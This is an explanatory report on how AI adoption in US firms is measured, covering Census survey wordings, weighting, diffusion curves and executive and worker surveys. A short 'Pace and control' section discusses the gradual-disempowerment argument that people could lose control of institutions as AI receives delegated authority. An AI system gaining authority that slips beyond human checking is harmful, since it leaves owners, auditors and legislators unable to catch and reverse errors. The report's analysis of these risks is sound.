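# How fast AI spreads through organizations and why the speed matters for risk

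## What it means for AI to spread through an organization

Artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through an economy as more organizations start to use it and as those already using it give it more of their work. Statistical agencies, central banks, payment companies and AI developers all try to measure this spread, mostly because they want to know how AI will affect productivity and jobs. The same measurements are relevant to safety because they bear on whether people could lose control of their institutions through ordinary purchases and reorganizations, without any dramatic event.

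Estimates of AI adoption vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, gives four US figures for November and December 2025, all from careful surveys: 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%. The 18% is the share of firms that use AI, counting a corner shop and a national retailer equally. The 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) for their jobs. The 54% is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, including workers who don't use them. The 78% is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use any kind of AI, including robotics and machine learning for data processing.

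### Adoption, depth and diffusion

Inconsistent terms make such figures harder to compare. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) criticizes researchers for treating adopting, using, investing in and implementing AI as the same thing, and for rarely stating which of these their data record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define clearer terms in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, innovation is the development of products that use those methods, and adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use such a product. A laboratory can release a much better model in a day, but a wholesaler still has to find a use for it, buy access and change how its staff work.

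An adoption rate is the share of firms or workers that use AI at all, under a stated definition and over a stated period. The rate can vary widely with the definition. *AI adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a 2018 government survey and counted a firm as an adopter only if it used AI in production. McElheran told MIT Sloan that this meant "not in invention, not in aspiration". A company could therefore sell AI products without counting as an adopter.

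Depth of use is how much an adopter uses AI, measured in business functions, tasks, workers and hours. An adoption rate gives almost no information about depth. Allen notes that in the survey behind the 41% figure, only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day of the previous week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports, from Census Bureau survey data, that 57% of US firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

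The distinction is much older than AI. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) studied American farmers' switch to hybrid seed from the 1930s on and found that almost none of them planted all their corn acreage with it on the first try. The share of farmers who had tried the seed was therefore much higher than the share of corn acreage planted with it.

Diffusion is the rise over time in both the adoption rate and the depth of use, and deeper use can contribute as much as new adoption. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, measured diffusion in the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the centrally managed version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organizations. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the volume of text the product generated grew about sevenfold overall and nearly fourfold among firms that were already customers in June 2025.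 If the starting volume was 100, the total reached about 700, and those existing customers generated almost 400 of it. About half of the growth therefore came from firms that an adoption rate would already have counted at the start.

### One firm, from a chatbot to an AI system that approves invoices

Suppose a purchasing clerk at a plumbing-parts wholesaler with 120 employees starts drafting emails to suppliers in January with a free chatbot on her own phone, without being asked. A survey of workers would pick this up. In March 2026, about 55% of US workers reported having used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). A survey of firms might well miss it, since the owner who fills in the form may not know about the chatbot or may not count her emails as the business using AI. The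 share of firms that reported using AI stayed between 17% and 20% over the winter and spring, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Payment records would miss it too, because the chatbot is free. The chatbot's provider has a log of her messages, but under a personal account, and Chatterji and colleagues exclude personal accounts from their data.

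In April the owner buys a business subscription for twenty of the staff, and the firm starts to show up in payment records. Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, reported in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that 46.6% of the businesses it covers paid for AI in December 2025. By September 2026 the share had passed half, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Payment records don't measure use, because the owner pays the same fee whether twenty people use the chatbot all day or nobody logs in. Chatterji and colleagues instead used a provider's logs, which let them follow each organization's messages and active users week by week, and they kept idle subscribers in the data as zeros. Those logs cover only one provider's product, though, so a wholesaler that had chosen a rival's chatbot would look like a firm without AI.

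In September the firm connects an AI system to its accounting software. At first the system compares each supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery note, and suggests whether to pay. A clerk checks the same papers and decides. This is augmentation, in which AI helps a person do a task. After two months without a serious error, the clerk stops repeating the comparison and only approves the payment. The comparison is now an example of automation, in which AI does a task in a person's place. Then the owner lets the system approve every invoice under $5,000 on its own, and a clerk checks a sample at the end of the month. This is delegation, in which AI also makes the decision, without a person approving each result.

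Very little of the available evidence would show the change. The adoption rate would stay the same, because the firm has reported using AI since April. The Census Bureau's supplementary questions on AI cover 15 business functions, including finance, so the wholesaler would report one more function than before, but it would do so whether the clerk or the system makes the decision. A question about task replacement comes closer. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of AI-using firms only augment tasks, and that 71% of the firms that have replaced tasks replaced a small number of them, but an owner could accurately count invoice approval as part of that "small number". Payment records would show a larger bill only if the vendor charges for the AI separately from the accounting software. The ChatGPT Enterprise logs would not include the system if it runs through a programming interface (API),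 which companies use to build a model into other software. Payroll records might eventually show that the clerk left and was not replaced, or an advertisement for her successor might mention AI tools, but neither would show whether a person or the system approves the payments.

Castellacci proposes counting applications instead of firms, where an application combines a technology, a business function and a purpose. Researchers would then count and describe the wholesaler's email drafting and invoice approval separately. Current research is far from this, since only four of the 44 firm-level studies he reviewed record what the AI is for.

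### Counting each firm once, or counting its workers

Much of the difference between published adoption rates comes from how they weight large firms. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. The choice matters in the United States because nearly all firms are small but most workers are at large ones. The table combines the size distribution in Allen with Census Bureau adoption rates up to early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) averaged those rates over six successive surveys. The 22.6% for the smallest firms is a simple mean of the rates for the four size classes below 50 workers.

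| Workers in the firm | Share of firms (%) | Share of employment (%) | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0 | 26.6 | 22.6 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 27.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 33.5 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 40.7 |

For the firm-weighted rate, multiply each adoption rate by the share of firms and add up:

0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%

For the employment-weighted rate, use the share of employment instead:

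0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%

Both lines use the same answers from the same firms. The smallest firms account for 21.5 of the 23 points in the first line, while the largest firms, less than 1% of all firms, account for about 23 of the 34 points in the second.

The 23% is close to the Census Bureau's national rate of 24.6% in the survey covering late September and early October, as charted by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An average over six surveys lags a little when the rate is rising. The 34% is probably too low. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives 18% of firms and 32% when weighted by employment, a proportionally wider gap than in the example. In 2018 data, McElheran and colleagues found under 6% and just over 18% on the same two measures. The example treats all firms with 250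 or more workers alike, but a company with 100,000 workers is more likely to use AI than one with 300, and it counts over three hundred times as much in the employment-weighted average.

An employment-weighted rate measures the share of workers whose employers report using AI, not the share who use it themselves. If the plumbing wholesaler answers yes, all 120 of its employees count, even the drivers who don't use AI.

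### The S-shaped curve and log-odds

Whether AI use spread faster among firms or workers also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. The Census Bureau's rate for firms rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, and the rate for workers rose by 9.7 points in the year to November, by Allen's figures. The worker rate rose more than twice as fast in points, but relative to their starting levels, the firm rate grew by 68% and the worker rate by 31%.

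A standard model of diffusion offers a way out. Griliches found that hybrid corn followed an S-shaped path almost everywhere: slow at first, fastest near the middle, slow again toward the end. The usual formula for such a path is the logistic curve,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

where p(t) is the adoption rate at time t, t0 is the moment when it passes 50%, and k sets the speed. At any moment the rate rises by k × p × (1 − p) per unit of time. One way to read this is as contagion. Non-users learn from users, so growth is slow while there are few users to learn from, and slow again once there are few non-users left. With k equal to 1 per year, adoption takes about four years to go from 12% to 88%. With k equal to 0.5 it takes eight.

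The odds of adoption are p/(1 − p), the number of users per non-user, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On a logistic curve, the log-odds equal k(t − t0), a straight line with slope k. Two readings from the same source are therefore enough to estimate k as the change in log-odds divided by the years between the readings.

Suppose four series start at the four estimates for late 2025 and all spread at the same speed, with an invented k of 0.5 per year.

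| Rate at the start (%) | Log-odds at the start | Rate a year later (%) | Gain in points | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −1.52 | 26.6 | 8.6 | 48 |
| 41 | −0.36 | 53.4 | 12.4 | 30 |
| 54 | 0.16 | 65.9 | 11.9 | 22 |
| 78 | 1.27 | 85.4 | 7.4 | 9 |

Every series gains 0.5 in log-odds. But the second appears to spread much faster than the fourth when measured in points per year, and the first appears clearly fastest when measured by percentage growth.

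One weakness of the formula above is that it assumes everyone eventually adopts, when adoption may stop at a lower ceiling. In western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrid corn leveled off at 30% to 60% of the acreage because it was unprofitable on poor land. An adoption rate of 30% is an early stage on a curve that ends at 100% but the midpoint of one that ends at 60%. Nobody knows the ceiling for AI among small firms, and Griliches pointed out that ceilings move when the product improves, as AI models keep doing. Log-odds of adoption also don't measure how much each firm relies on AI, so they can flatten near the ceiling while firms hand more and more decisions to AI.

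### Pace and control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state this way, through competitive pressure to replace people and delegate authority, without any AI system seizing power. If so, the pace of adoption may determine whether people can notice the loss and correct it. The owner of the wholesaler can cancel the $5,000 limit in an afternoon, as long as she still employs someone who knows how to check an invoice and can afford the checks while remaining competitive. Slow diffusion, over the decades predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, would give owners, auditors and legislators more time to find mistakes while they are still easy to reverse. But it would also spread the change over so many small steps that each might seem too minor to question, and most of them would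 not show up in the adoption rate, the figure most people watch.

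## The US Census Bureau's two-weekly business survey

Most of the firm-weighted rates given so far come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023. Allen considers it the best source for the share of US businesses that use AI, but it is easy to misread. The Bureau has reworded its main AI question twice, so the series has two breaks. In 2025, a chart of the numbers from before the first break led some readers to think large companies were giving up on AI.

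### Who answers, and for whom

According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses every year and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It invites one panel every two weeks, so each business is invited every 12 weeks. The Bureau replaces the whole sample after each business has been invited four or five times.

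One person answers for the whole firm. The late-2025 questionnaire, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), instructs respondents to include all the firm's US locations, subsidiaries and divisions, and encourages estimates. The main AI question covers only the previous two weeks and can be answered yes, no or do not know. The owner of a small plumbing-parts wholesaler could probably answer from memory. The respondent at a company with 50,000 employees has to answer for hundreds of offices, but needs to know of only one use of AI in any of them to say yes.

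The sample covers employers outside farming with receipts of at least $1,000. It leaves out government, railroads, religious organizations, investment funds and self-employed people without staff. BTOS therefore provides no information about AI in public agencies, which matters for the question of control. The sample also leaves out firms founded in 2024 or later, because the Bureau drew the 2025–26 sample from its 2023 register of businesses. Allen cites research finding that younger firms are active users of AI, which suggests that leaving them out lowers the measured rate a little.

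Nonresponse is a bigger problem. Participation is voluntary, and in late 2025 only about 20,000 firms answered each survey. For a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau added that winter, known as the AI supplement, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports about 117,000 responses, or roughly 10% of the firms invited. With so many responses, chance errors in the national rate are very small, but firms that answer may differ from firms that don't. Suppose 18% of those answering use AI, and the rate among the other 90% is five points lower. The true rate would then be

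0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 13 = 13.5%

If AI use were instead five percentage points higher among firms that didn't respond than among those that did, the true rate would be 22.5%. It is hard to guess which assumption is closer to the truth. Owners who like technology may be more willing to fill in an online form, while firms reorganizing around AI may be too busy to do so.

The Bureau corrects for part of this by giving more weight to respondents from groups with low response rates. It groups firms by state, sector and size, but uses only three size classes: up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more. A firm with 20 employees is therefore in the same class as one with 20,000, although firms with 250 or more workers use AI at nearly twice the rate of those with 20 to 49. Any resulting error would barely change the firm-weighted rate but could change an employment-weighted one considerably. Under either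 weighting, changes over time are more reliable than levels if the mix of responding firms stays roughly the same.

### Three wordings of one question

The first version of the question asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau chose this narrow wording to count AI that contributes to what a firm sells and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The wholesaler whose clerk uses a chatbot to write to suppliers would therefore not have counted as a user. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the share of businesses answering yes at 3.7% in September 2023. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, gives 4.6% for the beginning of 2024 and 10% for September 2025.

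A federal government shutdown then stopped the survey for six weeks. When collection resumed on November 17, 2025, the Bureau asked whether each firm used AI "in any of its business functions", and 17.3% said yes, up from 10%. Under the old wording, the rate had risen by 3.9 points over the year to September, or about a third of a point per month. Two more months of growth at that pace would account for less than one point of the 7.3-point increase. The new wording presumably accounts for nearly all the rest.

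The size of the jump in each sector suggests where firms were already using AI before the Bureau asked about those uses. Allen reports that the firm-weighted rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, implying a rise from just under 5% to about 12%. The rate in professional services, which includes law, accounting and consulting, rose by 10.6 points, or 47%, to about 33%. Many manufacturers apparently used AI in the office but not on the production line. Law firms produce their services in the office, so for them the two wordings are closer to being the same question.

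In the new series, the national rate of AI use rose slowly at first, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 19.5% in early May 2026, a gain of 2.2 points in 24 weeks. Over the next 22 weeks it rose 5.1 points to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied, which lists every survey. AI use rose later among the smallest firms. Between December and May, the Bureau found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and fewer than 20% of those with one to four used AI. By early October, the six-survey average for this smallest group was 23.3%, above the 21.1% for firms with five to nine employees, according to the chart in Willison.

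Firms predicted this rise fairly well. The Bureau also asks whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and Goldschlag found that under the first wording these expectations closely matched later use, including a faster rise that began in early 2025. In the winter of 2025–26, about 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The actual rate was 20.6% in late May and passed 22% in early August. Changes in wording can make expected and actual use hard to compare. In the summer of 2025, 13.7% of firms expected to be using AI "in producing goods or services" within six months, according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*, but six months later the Bureau was asking about a broader range of uses.

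### "Super Intelligence"

The third version dates from October 19, 2026. After Executive Order 14434 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", the Bureau began asking whether firms used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In the first survey with this wording, 24.2% of firms said yes, and in the next, 25.0% did.

The first of these figures is 0.4 points below the 24.6% that preceded it. Successive surveys go to different panels, and with about 20,000 responses, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. It makes more sense to compare each survey with the one 12 weeks earlier, which went to the same panel. The table does this with the series in Kent Applied.

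| Two weeks ending (2026) | Term in the question | Firms using AI (%) | 12 weeks earlier (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 9 | AI | 22.4 | 20.6 | +1.8 |
| August 23 | AI | 23.2 | 20.6 | +2.6 |
| September 6 | AI | 23.8 | 20.6 | +3.2 |
| September 20 | AI | 23.8 | 21.7 | +2.1 |
| October 4 | AI | 24.6 | 21.5 | +3.1 |
| October 18 | Super Intelligence | 24.2 | 21.8 | +2.4 |
| November 1 | Super Intelligence | 25.0 | 22.4 | +2.6 |

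The average gain was about 2.6 points in the five surveys before the renaming and 2.5 points in the two after it. The comparison is imperfect because the Bureau replaced its sample in late July, and only the last two rows follow the same panels. Chance could also hide an effect of about half a point. Still, there is no sign that the new name changed the share of firms answering yes.

Sector figures are noisier and could easily suggest otherwise. In health care and social assistance, the firm-weighted rate rose from 24.8% to 27.6% in the last survey before the renaming, then fell to 24.6% in the first one after it. Goldschlag puts the standard error of sector rates, a measure of how far chance typically moves them, at 1 to 3 points, so a three-point drop between two panels would not be unusual even if the renaming had no effect.

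More firms seem unsure how to answer. In late 2025, about 10% to 11% chose "do not know". After the renaming, the share was 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). That increase is too large to be due to chance. The new term is an obvious possible cause, since the same firms had last seen the question 12 weeks earlier with the familiar term. But IBTimes UK notes that nobody has established a link, and the way the Bureau made the change makes it hard to establish one.

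All firms got the new name at the same time, so no comparison group answered the old question in the same weeks. The Bureau also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and natural language processing, with business uses, such as "virtual SI agents for customer service". Clearer examples might help some respondents while the unfamiliar name confuses others. The share of unsure firms had also risen before the Bureau introduced the name "Super Intelligence". In the summer of 2025, under the first wording, ITPro reported that 6.5% of firms were unsure, and the share grew by about four points when the Bureau broadened the question. To isolate the effect of the name, the Bureau would have to assign the two terms to firms at random while keeping everything else the same.

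Uncertain answers also lower the main rate, because the Bureau keeps them in the denominator. With 25% saying yes and 13.9% unsure, the rate among firms that gave a definite answer is 25 / 86.1, or about 29%. If some firms that use AI switch from "yes" to "do not know" because they are confused, the published rate falls even though no firm has stopped using AI.

### The chart that seemed to show large firms retreating

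In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart of AI use by firm size, based on answers to the first wording of the survey question. Each point was an average of six successive surveys, enough to include every panel once. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the average share using AI fell from just under 14% to 12% over the summer. In Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, its chief economist, Torsten Sløk, saw the start of "a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies".

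Others went further. The finance professor Arpit Gupta, quoted by ITPro, shared the chart and wrote that "trillions in AI cap ex should probably be reconsidered", meaning the industry's spending on data centers and equipment. Fortune (2025) said that adoption among large firms had climbed steeply from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.2% in the second quarter of 2025, then reversed. Those appear to be the rates for firms of all sizes, since 3.7% matches the national figure for that month and 9.2% is far below the peak of nearly 14% in Apollo's chart. The national rate rose from 6.3% at the end of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, so firms as a whole were not retreating.

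The line for large firms rested on few answers. Only about 2.2% of BTOS responses in late 2025 came from firms with 250 or more employees, which is about 440 per survey. If the summer surveys were similar and the true rate was 13%, the standard error of one survey was roughly

√(0.13 × 0.87 / 440) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

One survey in ten would then differ from the true rate by more than 2.6 percentage points by chance alone, and the Bureau's weighting makes the error larger. The single August reading, which the data-graphics site Voronoi put at 9%, is therefore weak evidence.

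An average over six surveys varies less than a single survey, so the fall in Apollo's chart was probably more than chance. For such an average to lose two points within three or four surveys, the new surveys must average three or four points below the ones they replace. By the formula above, sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

The Bureau had also replaced the entire sample on July 14, 2025. By the time Sløk published his chart, about half of the surveys in the latest average came from the new firms. The Bureau had picked these firms from a newly built list, and they were answering for the first time. Their respondents may have understood "producing goods or services" differently from people who had already seen the question several times. Readers can't tell from the chart whether the drop reflects a real fall in use or a change in who was answering, and the chart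 didn't mark where the sample changed.

Later data rule out the idea that large companies were abandoning AI. Under the second wording, the average for large firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% by early October. It had still been around 12% or 13% when the first wording ended in September 2025, but most of the difference between 12% and 30% comes from the broader question, so the two series can't be joined into one line. Whether large companies briefly used less AI in production in the summer of 2025 will stay unknown, because the Bureau no longer asks about production use separately.

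The first wording also measured large firms poorly. Their rate of AI use more than doubled when the Bureau began asking about all business functions, while the national rate rose by about three-quarters. The 2025 chart had therefore tracked a fairly small part of what large companies were doing with AI. It contained almost no evidence of whether they were coming to depend on it, for instance in finance or human resources.

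### How far AI reaches inside firms

The AI supplement, which ran from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026, went beyond yes-or-no questions to cover which business functions use AI, how AI affects tasks and jobs, and what employees themselves do with AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* is the main analysis of the answers.

The employment-weighted rate for that winter, 32% compared with 18% of firms, depends on the answers of relatively few large companies. If firms with 250 or more workers made up 2.2% of responses here too, about 2,600 of them represent more than half of all private employment in the calculation.

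The same difference in weighting explains why published rates for a single sector disagree. The firm-weighted rate for finance was about 30% at the end of 2025, by Allen's figures, and 33.9% in early May 2026. For the information sector, which includes software and media companies, it was 39.7% in May. A poster on the supplement gives 52% for finance, 51% for information and 54% for professional services, without stating the weighting. These rates are most likely employment-weighted, because they are too high to be firm-weighted rates for whole sectors. Among very large firms in the same three sectors, the rates reach 50% to 60% firm-weighted and 60% to 70% employment-weighted.

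The sector rates also all leave out companies with establishments in more than one sector, which count only in the national total, according to the Census Bureau's notes on method. For example, a retailer that also runs warehouses and a software unit would be missing from the firm-weighted rate of 14% that the Bureau reports for retail trade in May 2026. These companies tend to be large, and large firms use AI more, so the published rates probably understate how common AI is in sectors with many of them.

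The typical adopter uses AI in only a few functions. The most common are sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%), while production, distribution and purchasing are near the bottom. Tabarrok reports that 64% of adopters changed nothing about the business in order to use AI. About 15% trained existing staff, another 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. These proportions suggest that AI was still an extra tool that the typical adopter could have dropped without much trouble.

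Workers used AI in their tasks in 23% of firms, compared with the main rate of 18%. Weighted by employment, the 23% becomes 41%. (The match with the 41% of workers in Allen's note who use generative AI themselves is a coincidence.) Bonney and colleagues conclude that employees sometimes use AI without their firm formally adopting it, and that firms sometimes adopt AI without employees using it in their own tasks. Part of the gap between 23% and 18% may arise because the question about employees covers the previous six months and the main question only two weeks. A firm whose staff tried a chatbot in August and gave it up could answer yes to the first and no to the second.

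Among firms whose employees use generative AI, 85% report using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for document analysis. According to Tabarrok, only 13% mention coding.

### Tasks and jobs

The supplement's closest question to the issue of control is whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do. The published answers seem to conflict. Tabarrok reports that 44% of AI-using firms said AI supplemented an employee's work, 10% that it took over a task and 11% that it introduced a new one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of users only augment tasks and 91% augment at least some. In a presentation of the same research, *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (2026), Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau says that about one firm in four uses AI to replace worker tasks.

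The figures are consistent if the higher ones exclude AI-using firms that ticked "none of the above". If 44% of all AI-using firms correspond to 91% of those reporting any effect on tasks, then about 48% report an effect. The 10% that replaced a task are about a fifth of that group, close to Jarmin's one in four. On this reading, roughly half of AI-using firms saw no effect on tasks, and about a third only augmented tasks, rather than two-thirds.

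Replacement was therefore rare across the economy. AI had replaced tasks at a tenth of the 18% of firms that use it, or about 2% of all firms. Of these, 22% said that AI had taken over a moderate number of tasks and 7.1% a large number, so AI replaced more than a few tasks at about one US firm in 200. Both shares have grown since the first supplement, two years earlier, when 13% reported a moderate number and 2.4% a large one. The comparison is rough, because the first supplement was run when the survey still used the narrower wording.

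Very few AI-using firms reported any effect on jobs. 2.0% said that AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.6%, 2.8% and 94.6%. These percentages weight all firms equally, but Tabarrok found essentially the same result when weighting firms by employment.

This is good evidence that AI had not led to widespread layoffs by early 2026, but weaker evidence about how much work had moved from people to AI. The question records only the direction of change, so a company that cut two jobs and one that cut two thousand give the same answer. An owner who uses AI to handle extra orders instead of hiring another clerk may well report no change. The national adoption rate has also risen by about seven points since the supplement ended.

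Bonney and colleagues tested which kinds of AI use go with job cuts using regressions, which compare firms that differ in one respect while holding other measured differences constant. Firms that used AI in more functions, or that had invested more in their operations to use it, were more likely to report lower employment. Once the regressions accounted for functions and investment, employees' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. At the wholesaler, the invoice system would therefore be a better predictor of a lost job than any number of staff writing emails with a chatbot. So a measure of how many workers use AI could miss the form of adoption most closely tied to replacing them.

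The regressions don't establish that broader use causes the cuts. Jarmin warns that it is difficult to attribute effects to AI using BTOS or other surveys. Firms with broader use also report better commercial performance, which could mean that AI helps them or that successful firms have more money to spend on it. Similarly, the decision to cut jobs could come before the broader use. A company that has already decided to shrink may put AI into more of its functions to manage with fewer people, and it would give the same survey answers as a company that bought the AI first and then found it needed fewer staff.

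## Surveys of executives and workers

BTOS responses come from whoever fills in the form for a firm. Other surveys go to senior executives, who decide what the firm buys, or to workers, who know whether they used a chatbot that week. Both groups report far more AI use than BTOS respondents do, though most of that use is light.

### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They added the questions to four existing business surveys, three of them run by central banks. Allen's 54% and 78% come from the American one, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, so they are not independent confirmation.

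In the American and British surveys, recruiters telephone executives to confirm who they are, and participants are not paid. Paid online surveys of executives attract people who pretend to be executives. Yotzov and colleagues cite research that found up to 80% impostors in surveys of narrowly defined groups. The central banks' names help with recruitment because executives like to maintain a relationship with the banks. Managers who value that relationship may run somewhat better organized firms than average, which could raise the measured rate of AI adoption.

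The main question lists six technologies and asks which of them, or any other, the business currently uses. The share of firms using at least one was 78% in the United States, 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany, 59% in Australia and 69% overall. Text generation with large language models was the most common (41%), followed by data processing with machine learning and image or video creation (about 30% each). Nine percent of firms used robotics.

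The 69% that Yotzov and colleagues report is closer to the share of workers whose employers use AI than to the share of firms that use it, because in every country except Australia they weight each answer by the firm's employment. They describe it as a share of firms, which is misleading. When they average the four countries, they weight each country by its number of responses, so Germany and the UK, with roughly 2,500 each, largely determine the result.

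Only the British survey had asked these questions before. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61% in the spring of 2025 to 71% that winter. Yet across the four countries, only 75% of firms expected to be using AI within the next three years, six points more than were already using it. Either adoption among these firms is close to its limit or the executives underestimate how fast it is rising.

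### An hour and a half a week

The survey also asks executives how often they use AI themselves in a typical working week. 28% said not at all, 41% up to one hour, 24% one to five hours and 7% more than five. To get an average, Yotzov and colleagues assign each answer a number of hours:

0.28 × 0 + 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5 ≈ 1.5 hours

The 7.5 hours for the heaviest users is an assumption. If they averaged 15 hours, the overall figure would be about 2.0 hours. Either way, AI took up a small part of these executives' week, although average use among those in the UK had grown by half in less than a year.

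More than 90% of executives reported that AI had not changed employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% reported that it had not changed productivity, defined as sales per employee. The average reported effect was about zero for employment and +0.29% for productivity.

These answers include firms that don't use AI. If all of the 11% reporting a productivity effect were among the 69% that use it, about 16% of users saw an effect. The answer scale is also coarse. The smallest change executives can choose is "less than 5%", which counts as 2.5% in the averages, and an executive who suspects a gain of half a percent may well choose "no impact". So the survey is good evidence against large effects by the end of 2025 but can't rule out small ones.

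### What executives expect, and what employees expect

The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and employment falling 0.7% at their own firms. That fall would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. Still, 63% expect no effect on employment. The average depends heavily on the 8% who expect to cut more than 5% of jobs, to whom Yotzov and colleagues assign a cut of 7.5%. If those firms cut 15% instead and nothing else changed, the average expected fall would be 1.3%.

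In December 2025, Yotzov and colleagues also put the questions to about 3,000 American employees. The employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while American executives expected it to reduce employment by 1.2%. Employees also expected a smaller productivity gain than the executives did, 0.9% against 2.3%.

Executives have better information about hiring than workers do, because they make the decisions and their forecasts partly reflect what they intend to do. Their past forecasts have been decent but not exact. In one check in *Firm Data on AI*, a firm that forecast ten percentage points more sales growth than another grew about five points more. That check covered total sales over one year, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI's contribution over three years. Surveys of executives also leave out firms that don't exist yet.

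British executives who expect to cut jobs say about two-thirds of the reduction will come from hiring fewer people. If so, most of the lost jobs would be ones that firms never advertise, as when a plumbing wholesaler doesn't replace a clerk who leaves. Employees would have trouble noticing this, which may be one reason they are optimistic.

### Productivity that executives see before the revenue does

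A second survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers, in the winter of 2025–26. It asked about productivity in two ways and got different answers. The median firm had 118 employees, and more than half the firms had invested in AI. Among those that hadn't, the most common reason was that the technology was still too immature, cited by 42%.

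The CFOs estimated that AI had raised labor productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain implied by AI's reported effects on revenue and headcount. For example, if AI adds 0.6% to revenue and headcount stays the same, revenue per worker rises by 0.6%. The implied gain was about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

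Baslandze and colleagues think the gap exists mostly because better work takes time to bring in more revenue. They also think some improvements in quality never show up in revenue. Other explanations fit equally well. CFOs may overrate an investment they approved, or the saved time may be real but produce nothing to sell. If the wholesaler's clerk finishes the invoices an hour earlier, the CFO can reasonably call her more productive, but revenue per worker doesn't rise unless the firm sells more pipe fittings or employs fewer people.

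Even the lower figures rely on executives' judgment of what AI caused, so the "measured" productivity was not measured independently. The comparison helps explain why Yotzov and colleagues found such a small effect. They asked about sales per employee, which is much closer to the implied figure than to a CFO's general impression. Executives who are asked only whether AI has made their firm more productive will probably give a more flattering answer.

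For 2026, the CFOs expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4%, with cuts at large companies and modest growth at small ones. They expected a larger change in the mix of jobs. They thought routine clerical work's share of employment would fall by more than two percentage points over three years, with part of that share going to engineers, data analysts and other technical staff.

### Asking workers directly

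The estimate that 41% of US workers use generative AI for their jobs comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked about generative AI since August 2024. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe the survey's method in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. Every quarter, the survey company Qualtrics invites adults aged 18 to 64 from an online panel of about 15 million people and collects about 5,000 responses. It targets the invitations so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex, education, income and several other characteristics. The researchers then weight the responses so that the sample also matches official employment statistics.

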